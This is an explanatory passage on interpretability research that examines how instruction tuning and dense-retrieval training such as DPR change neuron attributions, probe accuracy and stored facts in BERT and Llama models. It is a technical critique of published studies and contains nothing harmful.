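Instruction tuning mostly teaches a model how to respond, so one would expect it to disturb stored facts less. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their tuned versions using activation patching on pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". While the model judged the false statement, they replaced its activation at one layer and token position with the activation from the true statement, and measured how far the verdict moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and position and averaged the results over many pairs.

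The resulting maps were nearly identical. For Llama 3.1 8B (2024), the correlation between the base model's map and that of a tuned version was between 0.979 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements, one of which came from facts in the fine-tuning data. These correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are, because the researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them.

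Du and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that tuned models process the tested facts at the same words and depths as before. They conclude more broadly that post-training does not change where facts are stored. But each patch replaced the whole residual stream at one position, so the results would look the same if the model had switched to entirely different neurons within a layer. When they moved vectors between models, vectors from the base model almost always worked in the tuned one, but vectors from the tuned model often failed in the base one. Tuning had therefore added something that the base model's layers could not use.

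*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares the 200 neurons most involved in questions about capitals before and after instruction tuning, and concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces these neurons but preserves their distribution across layers. Only 29 of the 200 neurons were the same after tuning in Llama-3.2-1B, and 58 were in Qwen2.5-3B. In both models, most of the neurons were near the end of the model before and after tuning.

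Testing that conclusion requires knowing how much two searches of the same model would overlap. Two random lists of 200 from Llama-3.2-1B's roughly 131,000 feed-forward neurons would share fewer than one neuron on average, so an overlap of 29 is far above chance. But two searches of the same model might not overlap much more than that. When Chen and colleagues searched Llama 3, rewording a question changed most of the neurons found, with no training in between. A search that unstable would produce different lists before and after tuning even if tuning had changed nothing.

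Other comparisons found less change. Nearly all of Yona and colleagues' candidate entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B stayed the same after instruction tuning. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) examines "keystone" neurons, a small set with an outsized effect on the model, and reports high overlap between those in base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3, but much lower overlap in Gemma 3. These studies looked for different things, and the entity cells were in early layers while the neurons for capitals were mostly in late ones. Perhaps tuning mostly preserves the early steps that identify an entity and changes the late steps that turn the result into an answer. Nobody has tested this on the same facts in the same model.

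Tuning can also change which answer a model gives without changing what it has stored. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studies prompts that assert something false, for example that a footballer plays basketball. When the false claim was brief, tuned models gave the stored fact more often than base models did. The attention heads involved overlapped by 0.60 to 0.82 between base and tuned versions, where 0.60 would mean that two lists of 20 heads shared 15. The paper concludes that tuning adjusts the strength of an existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

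A change in neuron scores may not affect recall. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which most feed-forward neurons could be removed with little change to a model's predictions. A convincing comparison would therefore switch off each list of neurons in both models. It would also score contributions to the same answer in both, as *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) does for models before and after an edit.

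### Training a model to match differently worded texts

Contrastive retrieval training resembles the biography experiments in that it presents related content in different words. For example, it pulls together the vectors of a question about where someone was born and the passage that answers it. This might strengthen the link between a person's name and their attributes, as varied biographies did.

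However, language-model training penalises a model for failing to produce "Princeton", while retrieval training only requires it to rank a passage that already contains "Princeton" above others. If the other passages are about different people, matching the name is enough. If they are about the same person's career, the retriever must also match the idea of birth, but it still doesn't have to supply the city. Recalling the city could help, because it would bring the question's vector closer to that of the right passage. Retrieval training might therefore improve access to facts the model has already learned, much as further training on the rarer people did, while putting little pressure on it to store new ones.

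*The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that recalling facts and recognising them emerge at different points in training, which provides some support for treating these abilities separately. Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that contrastive learning encourages general features over memorisation, while their rewriting helps a model memorise facts in a more accessible form. They say that fine-tuning is often too late to fix facts that a model has stored badly, and a retriever based on BERT starts from the type of pretraining that did worst in their experiments.

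The instruction-tuning results suggest that retrieval training could change which neurons score highest while leaving the distribution of top-scoring neurons across layers similar, even if the facts are still stored in the same places. If matching strengthens access, the biography experiments imply that a probe given only a person's name will read their attributes more accurately after retrieval training than before, at least for facts the model had already learned. The experiments give no reason to expect more neurons to pass an attribution threshold.

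## What contrastive retrieval training does to the neurons

Reichman and Heck found that many more neurons in BERT passed the attribution threshold after DPR training than before. They concluded that retrieval training decentralises knowledge, giving the model more routes to each fact. Yao and colleagues later also found an increase with DPR, but a decrease with two other retrievers. The increase might also come from changes in the model's output vector that have little to do with how it stores facts.

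### How DPR training works

A question-answering system often starts by finding a few passages that may contain the answer, which a second model then reads. Before dense passage retrieval (DPR), most systems found passages by matching keywords, commonly with a scoring formula called BM25. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) instead compared a vector for the question with vectors for the passages. Its example paired the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" with a passage that mentions "the villain Sauron". An encoder can learn to give these two texts similar vectors even though their important words differ.

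DPR consists of two copies of BERT-base, one for questions and one for passages. BERT places a marker called CLS at the start of every input, and DPR uses the final vector at that position as the embedding of the whole text. DPR scores a passage by taking the dot product of its embedding and the question's. Because the encoders work separately, Karpukhin and colleagues could encode 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance and only the question at search time.

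Let q be the question's vector, p⁺ the right passage's vector, and p₁ to pₙ the vectors of n wrong passages. The training loss is

L = −log [exp(q · p⁺) / (exp(q · p⁺) + exp(q · p₁) + … + exp(q · pₙ))]

The fraction is a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the right passage scores 2 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41. If all three passages had the same score, the loss would be 1.10.

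Training lowers the loss by following its gradient. For the question's vector, a step of size 1 adds

(1 − 0.665) p⁺ − 0.245 p₁ − 0.090 p₂

This pulls the question towards the right passage and pushes it away from the wrong ones, more strongly from the one with the higher score. For example, let q and p⁺ both be (1, 1), p₁ be (1, 0) and p₂ be (1, −1), which gives the scores above. The step adds (0, 0.425), so the question moves to (1, 1.425). The scores become 2.425, 1 and −0.425, and the right passage's probability rises to 0.770. Real training moves the question vector indirectly, by passing the gradient back through the encoder and adjusting the weights that produced the vector.

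The question's first coordinate stayed the same because all three passages have a 1 there, so it can't affect which one ranks first.

In practice, each question has far more than two wrong passages. Karpukhin and colleagues processed 128 questions at a time, each with its right passage and one that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. They also used the passages of the other 127 questions as wrong passages. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) notes that this gives each question 255 wrong passages.

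On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, DPR's top 20 passages included the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. In a separate test, DPR beat BM25 after training on just 1,000 examples. So few examples could hardly teach BERT much about the world, which raises the question of what the training changes inside the network.

### The rise in above-threshold neurons

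After DPR training, Reichman and Heck's question encoder had more above-threshold neurons in every block's intermediate layer, where the units usually called neurons are. They also counted the outputs of the second linear map as neurons. In these output layers, the number above the threshold fell in early blocks and otherwise stayed about the same. The passage encoder showed similar trends, except that the number in its first intermediate layer fell after training.

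They also published separate counts for eight questions, along with whether each model's top passage contained the answer.

| Subject of the question | BERT's top passage has the answer | DPR's top passage has the answer | Above-threshold units, BERT | Above-threshold units, DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion in the Robinson map projection | No | No | 220 | 1,323 |
| The government's chief legal adviser | No | No | 65 | 831 |
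| Kenya's type of government | Yes | No | 74 | 287 |
| Whether pure metals consist of atoms or ions | Yes | No | 69 | 1,268 |
| The villain in *The Lord of the Rings* | No | Yes | 100 | 533 |
| When manatees became listed as endangered | No | Yes | 42 | 1,522 |
| When Wesley left *Last of the Summer Wine* | Yes | Yes | 38 | 1,024 |
| Mozart's first composition | Yes | Yes | 74 | 364 |

The count rose for every question, and the average went from 85 to 894. The highest count, 1,522, is only about 3% of the 46,080 units in BERT-base's two kinds of layer.

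Reichman and Heck suggest that having more neurons for each question gives the model finer control over its search. The table doesn't support this, because DPR averaged fewer above-threshold units on the four questions where its top passage contained the answer (861) than on the four where it didn't (927). The table also can't show how often either model succeeds, because it has two questions for each combination of success and failure.

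The success labels are a rough guide to how well the models understood the questions. BERT's top passage for the question about Wesley, a character in a British sitcom, came from an article about a band called Naif. It presumably counted as a success because it contained the right date. On the question about Kenya, all five of DPR's top passages came from articles on Kenyan government or politics, but this counted as a failure because the first passage lacked the answer.

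### Many keys to the same knowledge

Reichman and Heck interpret the intermediate units as keys and the output units as values. On their account, DPR training adds ways of reaching what BERT knows without changing the knowledge itself. The model goes from depending on a single precise key, which a question has to match closely, to having many keys that are each less precise, so differently worded questions can reach the same information. They interpret the falls in the early output layers as reduced access to knowledge about syntax.

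This would be useful in a retriever, which has to match "bad guy" with "villain". But the units they counted don't match the keys and values in Geva and colleagues' account. In that account, every key has its own value vector, so when more keys are strongly active, the layer also writes out more value vectors. An output unit, by contrast, is one coordinate of the layer's total output, and all 3,072 neurons in the block can contribute to it.

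A steady number of active output units therefore doesn't show that the additional neurons lead to the same information. Suppose a layer has two output units. Neurons with the value vectors (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, −2) all write to both units, but they push the residual stream in different directions. To find out whether new keys lead to old knowledge, researchers would have to compare the neurons' value vectors or test how each neuron affects the ranking of passages.

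The claim about multiple routes also needs a test of redundancy. In the toy model, several neurons contribute in both case B and case C, but only case C has two separate routes. Reichman and Heck did not switch off groups of neurons to see whether DPR could still find the right passage, and they did not compare the neurons that different wordings of a question activate. Their counts could reflect either more routes or one route that involves more neurons.

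### Other retrievers and a smaller rise

Yao and colleagues repeated the analysis on Natural Questions and on MS MARCO, a dataset of web searches. They added two retrievers that produce embeddings differently. Contriever averages the final vectors of all the tokens, a method called mean pooling. RepLlama uses the vector at a marker placed at the end of the text.

| Retriever | Original model | Source of the embedding | Intermediate neurons above the threshold |
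|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | BERT-base (2018) | CLS vector | 32–41% more |
| Contriever | BERT-base (2018) | Average over tokens | Fewer in every layer |
| RepLlama | Llama 2 7B (2023) | Vector at the end marker | Fewer |

The rise in DPR appeared on both datasets. The tested DPR encoders had been trained only on Natural Questions, so the result on MS MARCO suggests that the rise does not depend on familiar questions. The drop in the early output layers recurred in the question encoder, but the passage encoder's output layers kept a steady level of activity throughout, with higher attribution in the later blocks. Reichman and Heck had reported similar trends in the two encoders.

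The replication also seems to show a much smaller rise in DPR, although the direction is the same. If a typical question had 85 above-threshold units in untrained BERT, an increase of 32–41% would raise that to 112–120, but the average for Reichman and Heck's eight questions was 894. The comparison is rough because their counts may include output units and they selected the questions. Differences in the number that each group attributed to the neurons could also account for much of the gap.

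Yao and colleagues chose the 1% threshold because it showed a clear trend, which may make the fall in RepLlama's neuron count look stronger than it is, though they report similar results at other settings. They used the same threshold for the original Llama model, so the lower cut-off alone can't explain why RepLlama had fewer neurons above it.

Yao and colleagues suggest that mean pooling leads Contriever to rely less on specialised neurons. But Contriever differs from DPR in training data as well as pooling, since it learns from unlabelled text rather than from questions paired with passages. RepLlama differs from DPR in architecture, size and training data, and Yao and colleagues tested a version trained with LoRA, which adjusts a model through small added matrices. Training the same BERT model on the same data, once with the CLS vector and once with mean pooling, would isolate the effect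 of pooling.

Yao and colleagues conclude that DPR training mainly changes which neurons are active, without fundamentally reorganising the stored knowledge. This is a weaker claim than Reichman and Heck's. Yao and colleagues doubt that neuron attribution is reliable for dense retrieval, but they did not test this.

### Strong neurons that recur across questions

At every threshold Reichman and Heck tried, fewer neurons exceeded the threshold in BERT before retrieval training than in DPR, but those neurons did so on more of the questions. This result, reported in their appendix, seems to contradict their description of BERT, which implies that different facts depend on different neurons before retrieval training.

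If mostly the same neurons are strong whatever the question is about, BERT is unlikely to store particular facts in them. They could be general-purpose neurons, like the eight in GPT-2's last layer that recurred on unrelated prompts. In that case, BERT's low counts would not be evidence of concentrated storage.

As an invented example, suppose that 80 of the 85 neurons that pass on a typical question in untrained BERT are the same for every question, and that 94 of the 894 that pass after training are too. The number that depend on what the question is about would then rise from five to 800. Before training, the embedding would have depended mostly on neurons unrelated to the question, and training would have made it respond to the question's content. It would be misleading to describe this change as spreading out a concentrated fact.

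Researchers could test whether the strong neurons are specific to a fact by comparing how many are shared by two wordings of one question with how many are shared by questions about different facts. Fact-specific neurons should overlap much more between the two wordings. If the two overlaps are similar in BERT before retrieval training, its few strong neurons are general-purpose. The same comparison in DPR would show whether the additional neurons are specific to a fact, to a topic such as endangered animals, or only to certain words.

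### What the CLS vector contains before training

BERT's pretraining directly trains the CLS vector on only one task, predicting whether one piece of text follows another. It does not train the vector to summarise a single question, so there is no reason to expect many of the neurons that process the question's words to strongly affect it. In DPR training, the question affects the passage ranking only through the CLS vector. More neurons would then affect that vector even if BERT's stored facts had not moved.

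This could raise the counts in early blocks as well as late ones, because Reichman and Heck's scores cover a neuron's effects at every word. A neuron that processes "manatees" in an early block can only get a high score if its output reaches the CLS vector. Vast and colleagues found a related pattern in BERT models trained to judge relevance. Stopping the other tokens from sending information to CLS in the early and middle blocks did little damage to the ranking, which suffered only when they also did this in the last few blocks.

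Untrained BERT's CLS vector evidently captured the general topic of the manatee question, since its top five passages included ones about the ivory trade and the Endangered Species Act. DPR also found two passages from an article on manatee conservation.

Another possibility is that a few coordinates with extreme values dominate the untrained vector. *BERT Busters* (2021) identifies two such coordinates, 308 and 381, in uncased BERT-base, the model DPR starts from. Coordinate 308 has a large magnitude in most layers. Much of the effect comes from layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant.

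*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) compared pairs of words by cosine similarity, the dot product of their vectors after scaling both to length 1. In the later layers of several models, between one and five coordinates drove most of the variation in similarity. In BERT's layer 11, the similarities calculated after removing one coordinate explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. The vectors came from ordinary words, so the figure might be different for CLS.

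An extreme coordinate could keep a neuron count low. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a different coordinate, and normalisation then multiplies the first coordinate by 20. If the researcher attributes the sum of the coordinates to the neurons, the first neuron scores 20 and the others score 1 each. A threshold of 10% of the top score is then 2, so only the first neuron passes. If training reduces the multiplier to 5, the threshold falls to 0.5 and all ten pass, although no neuron has changed.

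Whether this happened in DPR depends on what Reichman and Heck attributed and on how training changed the extreme coordinates. A simple check would be to repeat the count without coordinates 308 and 381. If untrained BERT's count then rose close to DPR's, most of the difference between them would come from the form of the output vector.

### How contrastive training spreads embeddings

Untrained embeddings are also unusually similar to one another, a property called anisotropy. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites measurements from 2019 showing that vectors from BERT and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone, so even two random sentences have similar vectors. According to *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023), earlier studies found anisotropy in both CLS vectors and averaged token vectors.

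Contrastive training counteracts it. In the three-passage example, a step of size 1 would move the right passage by 0.335q and the wrong ones by −0.245q and −0.090q. These movements sum to zero, so the part the passages share, their average, stays at (1, 0). Their total squared distance from that average rises from 2 to 3.2. In BERT, layer normalisation also limits the length of the final vector unless its learned scaling factors increase, so larger differences between texts must come partly from shrinking the part that all texts share.

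*SimCSE* (2021) reports, with support from both theory and experiments, that contrastive training spreads the variation in sentence embeddings more evenly over many directions. Before training, the embeddings vary mostly along a few dominant directions.

*KaLM* (2024) proves a related result and applies it to decoders. The contrastive loss is the sum of a term that pulls matching texts together and a term that pushes texts apart. For N embeddings of length 1, with average similarity A between different texts and a scaling constant τ, the second term U satisfies

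U ≥ ((N − 1) / (τN)) A + 1 / (τN)

Lowering U therefore lowers the maximum possible value of A. For example, if all the embeddings are identical, A is 1 and U can't be below 1/τ, so training has to separate them to reduce U further. The proof doesn't apply directly to DPR, whose embeddings can have different lengths, but the DPR loss has the same two parts.

DPR itself also shows evidence of spreading. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) describes further training of DPR on questions about a single relation, such as place of birth. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the passages that answer these questions were tightly clustered before this training and more spread out afterwards. Such maps can distort distances, but the retrieval results also suggest spreading. Training only the passage encoder raised accuracy on birthplaces to 72.8%, whereas training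 only the question encoder helped little.

The passage encoder matters so much because the retriever scores passages with a dot product. If two passages have nearly the same vector, the gap between their scores, q · (p₁ − p₂), is small for any question vector q of ordinary length. Since the passage encoder has to separate millions of similar texts, training may change it differently from the question encoder. This might be related to the different output layers that Yao and colleagues found, although they did not test it.

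More even embeddings could raise neuron counts without changing how the model stores facts. If a few neurons produce the part of the embedding that all texts share, they have the highest scores while that part is large. When that part shrinks, the threshold falls, and neurons that produce the differences between texts can pass it.

This explanation doesn't easily account for the results from Contriever and RepLlama. Both were trained contrastively, so their embeddings should also have become more even, but fewer of their neurons passed the threshold. The effect of contrastive training on embeddings therefore can't by itself explain the rise in DPR. Such training also doesn't necessarily remove dominant coordinates. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* compares nineteen encoders and finds that these coordinates still affect which similarity measure works best.

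The explanation based on the untrained CLS vector fits Contriever better. Contriever averages over all tokens, and that average reflects the words of a question even before retrieval training, so there is less reason for the number of contributing neurons to rise. RepLlama is harder to explain because, in Llama's pretraining, the text after an end marker is usually unrelated to the text before it, so the vector at that marker should also start out as a poor summary. Either the explanation is incomplete, or RepLlama's larger size, decoder architecture or different training method reversed the effect.

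The rival explanations could also be true at the same time. The CLS vector could start to carry more of a question's content while its dominant coordinates weaken, and both changes would raise the count. A fall in the highest attribution score would point to a change in the dominant coordinates or the shared part of the embedding. If the highest score stayed the same while many small ones rose, more neurons would really be contributing to the output.

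### Neurons in models that judge relevance

Vast and colleagues' 2026 study of cross-encoders avoids some of these problems because a cross-encoder outputs a single relevance score. They gave each model a question with one relevant and one irrelevant passage, converted the difference between the two passages' scores to a probability, and attributed that probability to neurons. The probability in the DPR loss has the same form when there is only one irrelevant passage. A neuron that raises both scores equally gets no credit, so general-purpose neurons should be less likely to dominate.

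The study examined three models based on BERT's architecture: MiniLM, with 33 million parameters, and two sizes of MonoBERT. For each of ten collections of questions and passages, it listed the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores. Four of the collections came from MS MARCO, the models' training domain, and six covered other domains, including finance and biomedicine.

In MiniLM, largely the same neurons were on the lists for all six other collections. Neurons that help rank passages about both finance and medicine can hardly be specific to one fact, so they are more likely to be involved in general matching. In both MonoBERT models, almost no neuron was on all six lists.

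Six lists can have almost no neurons common to all of them even when pairs of lists overlap substantially. The top 1% of BERT-base's feed-forward neurons is about 369. If each neuron on the first list had an independent 50% chance of appearing on each of the other five, only about 12 would be on all six, even though each of the other lists would share about half its neurons with the first. The contrast with MiniLM is more informative, because so much agreement across six lists is very unlikely by chance.

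The two MonoBERT models also provide a clue about the role of contrastive training. Vast and colleagues trained the base version with a contrastive loss, while the large version learned to classify passages as relevant or irrelevant. Each model relied on different neurons in different collections. Both share BERT's pretraining, whereas MiniLM learned to imitate the attention patterns of a larger model. Vast and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining, which randomly switches off units, may have left MonoBERT with several ways of doing the same thing. If so, some of the redundancy that Reichman and Heck attribute to retrieval training could already be present in BERT before that training.

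This is a hypothesis based on three models, and Vast and colleagues did not test it by removing groups of neurons. Their comparisons between trained models also can't show how training changed the number of important neurons, especially because a list of the top 1% always has the same length.

Vast and colleagues' results are another reason to be cautious about attribution. In the MonoBERT models, attribution gave high scores to some attention heads that send information to the markers separating the question from the passage, but other tests indicated that these markers carry little or no information about relevance. The researchers think the heads may direct attention there to avoid mixing in information from elsewhere, and they conclude that the method doesn't always find the neurons that matter for relevance.

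Applying their score to DPR would test decentralisation more convincingly. Researchers could attribute the right passage's lead over a wrong one to neurons in BERT before and after contrastive training, then switch off the highest-scoring neurons in growing groups. If training creates additional routes, DPR should still rank the right passage first after losing groups of neurons that would each be enough to make BERT fail before this training. The comparison would have to use questions that both models answer correctly with similar starting leads, because a model with a larger lead can lose more neurons before its ranking changes.

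## Whether retrieval training adds knowledge, and how retrievers handle varied queries

Reichman and Heck also claim that DPR training adds no facts to BERT, so a retriever can find only facts already stored in its base model. If they are right, better retrieval training can't make up for gaps in pretraining. They base the claim on two experiments, one with linear probes and one in which they removed facts from BERT before DPR training. Both experiments have weaknesses, and results on questions about obscure people suggest that there is no such strict limit.

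### Linear probes before and after training

In the probing experiment, Reichman and Heck trained linear classifiers to pick the right passage from several, using a frozen model's vectors for the question and passages. The questions came from Natural Questions, and the wrong passages were hard negatives, which look relevant but don't answer the question. They trained a separate classifier for each layer and each number of passages.

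| Passages to choose from | Accuracy by chance | BERT, final layer | DPR, final layer | DPR, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

BERT did slightly better than DPR in the final layer, and the gap grew with the number of passages. Most of the gap disappears if we compare each model's best layer. With five passages, DPR matched or beat BERT in every layer up to the tenth and fell behind only in the last two.

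The researchers say that a correct passage and a hard negative usually differ by one or two key facts. They infer that a model whose vectors separate the two probably knows which facts matter, and that DPR training adds little to this knowledge. But the correct passage states the answer, so a model could recognise that a passage about "the villain Sauron" answers a question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* without being able to recall Sauron's name.

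### Why equal probe accuracy can go with unequal retrieval

A probe applies learned weights to the vectors, whereas DPR can only take their dot product. Suppose a model gives questions about manatees the vector (1, 0) and questions about metals (0, 1), but reverses the two for passages. The dot product would always pick the wrong passage, while a probe could learn to compare the question's first coordinate with the passage's second and always pick the right one. Contrastive training could swap the coordinates in one encoder so that the dot product always picked the right passage, but the probe's accuracy would stay the same.

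The probe in Yao and colleagues' replication could not make even that comparison. They joined the vectors of the question and the passages end to end, multiplied the result by a matrix and added constants. With passage x in the first position and passage y in the second, such a probe picks the first if

a · q + b · x + c · y + d > 0

where q is the question's vector and the probe learns a, b, c and d. No term combines the question with a passage. Suppose passage P answers question Q, and passage S answers question R.

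| Question | First passage | Second passage | The score should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | P | S | Positive |
| Q | S | P | Negative |
| R | P | S | Negative |
| R | S | P | Positive |

The two scores that should be positive have the same sum as the two that should be negative, because both sums contain the same terms. No choice of weights can therefore get all four cases right. The dot product can, for example when Q and P are both (1, 0) and R and S are both (0, 1).

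If the right passage appears in a random position, a probe of this kind gains nothing from the question and can only learn what right passages tend to look like. For instance, they might come from the opening of an article more often than hard negatives do. Training the same probe without the question would show whether its accuracy depends on matching passages to questions. Reichman and Heck don't give their probe's formula. An accuracy of 84% seems high for a classifier that can't use the question, so their probe may have worked differently.

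Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, found a large change by examining the vectors another way. They fed DPR's embeddings into BERT's original word-prediction layer, which DPR training leaves unchanged, and ranked the vocabulary for each question and passage. Of the words that a question and its right passage share, 63% were in the question's top 20 and 53% were in the passage's after DPR training, up from 16% and 8% before. Training had made the two vectors reflect the same words, as matching by dot product requires, and the probes had not detected this change.

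### Probes on other retrievers

Yao and colleagues got lower accuracies than Reichman and Heck, but they also found that, overall, retrieval training did not improve the probe's accuracy for DPR on either Natural Questions or MS MARCO. Reichman and Heck had reported identical accuracies for the question and passage encoders in every layer, which is surprising for two networks with different weights. In the replication, the passage encoder often did worse, perhaps because it has to compress longer texts.

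The replication also tested the two encoders together, as DPR uses them, but the probe generally did better with ordinary BERT. The probe therefore seems unlikely to measure a model's ability to retrieve.

Contriever and BERT had similar accuracy when both used averaged token vectors. RepLlama was the exception, with accuracy in deeper layers 18–22% higher than the original Llama 2's. The gap appeared after about layer 12 and was largest when there were more passages to choose from. In this case, contrastive training made more information available to a probe, contrary to what the BERT results suggest.

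That information may not be new to the model. The probe read only the vector at the end marker, and training could have moved information there that Llama had already computed at other positions. Probing the average of the vectors at all positions would help distinguish these cases, because information that had only moved would also show up in the average before training.

### Removing facts before retrieval training

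The fact-removal experiment tests more directly whether DPR training adds facts. If it doesn't, a fact removed from BERT beforehand should still be missing afterwards. Reichman and Heck randomly chose 284 questions for which both DPR and a probe on BERT had picked the right passage. GPT-4 turned each question and its answer into a sentence and then wrote a false version of it. The researchers used three editing methods to overwrite the true fact in BERT with the false one. They counted a fact as removed if the probe could no longer pick the right passage. They then applied DPR training to the edited models.

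| Editing method | What it changes in BERT | Removed facts still absent after DPR training |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-Patcher | Adds a small component to the last layer for each fact | 87% |
| MALMEN | Adjusts the weights of the last three layers | 81% |
| MEND | Adjusts the weights of the last three layers | 100% |

The researchers conclude that DPR training cannot restore a removed fact. However, two of the editing methods left 13% and 19% of the facts recoverable. This weakens the conclusion, because either the edits had not removed those facts or DPR training restored them.

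The paper also doesn't report how many facts each method removed. If MEND removed ten and all ten stayed absent, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 74% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If it removed all 284 and they all stayed absent, the limit would be 99%.

A failed probe is weak evidence that the model has lost a fact. An edit to the last layers changes the vectors that the probe takes as input, so the probe might fail even if the model still stores the fact. Asking the edited model to fill in the blank in "The villain in *The Lord of the Rings* is ___" would test its knowledge more directly. Even a wrong answer wouldn't prove that the fact is gone, because the work on editing layers away from the traced one showed that an edit can override a fact without erasing it.

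The false replacements cause another problem. Suppose an edit makes BERT associate the villain with Legolas. After DPR training, the question's vector may still be closer to passages about Legolas. The retriever would then miss the passage on Sauron because it had acquired a false association, not because it lacked a fact. A method that made BERT uncertain about the villain without supplying a wrong name would avoid this.

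The experiment also lacks a control for facts that would have been lost without an edit. Training DPR again from unedited BERT, with a different random order of examples, would probably change some of its 284 correct choices. The questions that count as removed may be especially prone to this, because editing is most likely to change the probe's choice when the right passage scores only slightly higher than the others, and retraining can also easily reverse a small difference. An unedited control, and another with edits to unrelated facts, would show how much of the 81–100% comes from removing the fact in question. Yao and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, so the result comes from one study of one retriever.

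### Questions about unfamiliar people

A search system can find a passage that states someone's birthplace without storing that fact itself. BM25 does this well using only word counts. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about 24 kinds of fact, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" BM25's top 20 passages contained the answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 49.7% for DPR. For questions about someone's child, the figures were 85.0% for BM25 and 19.2% for DPR.

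DPR did well on the most common entities but got worse quickly as entities became rarer, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity. DPR also did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions. This is what one would expect if a retriever depends on knowledge already stored in the model.

But further training on one kind of question removed most of the problem, even for new entities. The researchers built training sets of up to 8,000 facts for each of three relations and made sure that no token from these facts appeared in the test facts. The table shows how often the top 20 passages contained the answer.

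| Subject of the question | DPR | DPR trained on the same wording | DPR trained on another wording | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 25.4% | 73.9% | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| Headquarters | 70.0% | 84.0% | 79.9% | 85.0% |
| Creator | 54.1% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 72.6% |

The extra training could not have added the test birthplaces to DPR, since it involved different people and places. BERT might already have stored them, but that seems unlikely for so many obscure people. A simpler explanation is that DPR learned to give weight to names and to passages that mention a birth. Retrieval then improved without the model having to store the answers, so pretrained knowledge can't be a strict limit on retrieval.

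However, the improvement was narrow. Training on birthplaces lowered DPR's accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8% and raised its average over all 24 kinds of fact only to 56.2%. More varied training data helped more broadly. When the researchers trained DPR on PAQ, a large collection of automatically generated questions, the average was 59.3%, compared with 45.1% for a version they trained on Natural Questions.

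### When the embedding loses a name

Ram and colleagues found a likely reason for these failures by using BERT's output layer to see which words an embedding reflects. DPR failed to find a passage giving Michael Jack's birthplace when given the question "Where was Michael Jack born?" The passage's title contains his name, but "michael" ranked quite low among the words its embedding reflected. The researchers call this kind of loss "token amnesia".

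To see whether it was common, they took questions for which BM25 ranked a correct passage in its top five. For each question, they recorded the lowest rank that the passage's embedding gave to any word the passage shared with the question. These ranks were typically much worse when DPR failed to find the passage.

This is a correlation, but the researchers also tested a remedy that needs no retraining. For each word in the vocabulary, they found a vector that makes BERT's output layer predict that word. They then averaged the vectors for the words in a text, giving rare words more weight, and added the result to the text's embedding:

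new embedding = old embedding + λ × (weighted average of word vectors, scaled to length 1)

With λ set to 5, DPR's accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 49.7% to 65.4%, close to the 66.2% that BM25 achieves with BERT's tokens. Without the weighting, the score on a separate development set was 57.7% instead of 65.2%. The added vectors contain no facts about Michael Jack beyond the words of his name and of the passage, so much of DPR's trouble with rare entities seems to come from losing the words that identify them.

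Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, added a different kind of information. Their system looks up the entities mentioned in a text and gives a BERT-based retriever a vector for each one, which they computed from Wikipedia passages about that entity. This raised accuracy on EntityQuestions from 56.8% to 69.4%, with the largest gains for rarer entities. (Their baseline was better than the earlier 49.7% because they trained it on four datasets.)

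Accuracy was still 64.9% when random vectors replaced the informative ones. A random vector contains no facts about a person, but the question and the passage receive the same vector if they mention the same person, so it works like a label. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore seems to come from identifying the entity, and the rest from what the vectors contain.

Pretraining still makes a large difference. When Yamada and colleagues applied the same DPR training to RetroMAE, a version of BERT pretrained for retrieval, it scored 70.9% without any added vectors. This fits a weaker form of Reichman and Heck's claim, although RetroMAE's advantage may come from better embeddings rather than more facts. Other newer retrievers of BERT's size scored 71–72%, about the same as BM25, so DPR's large deficit is no longer typical of dense retrievers. However, *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports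 that retrievers have a systematic problem with rare entities, so search alone cannot make up for a language model's lack of the same knowledge.

### When the model already has an answer in mind

Pretrained knowledge can also influence a search without limiting it. Ram and colleagues noticed that DPR's embedding of a question about how many judges sit on the US Supreme Court reflected the answer, "nine". This could help DPR find the right passage, but it could also make DPR favour passages that agree with what it learned in pretraining.

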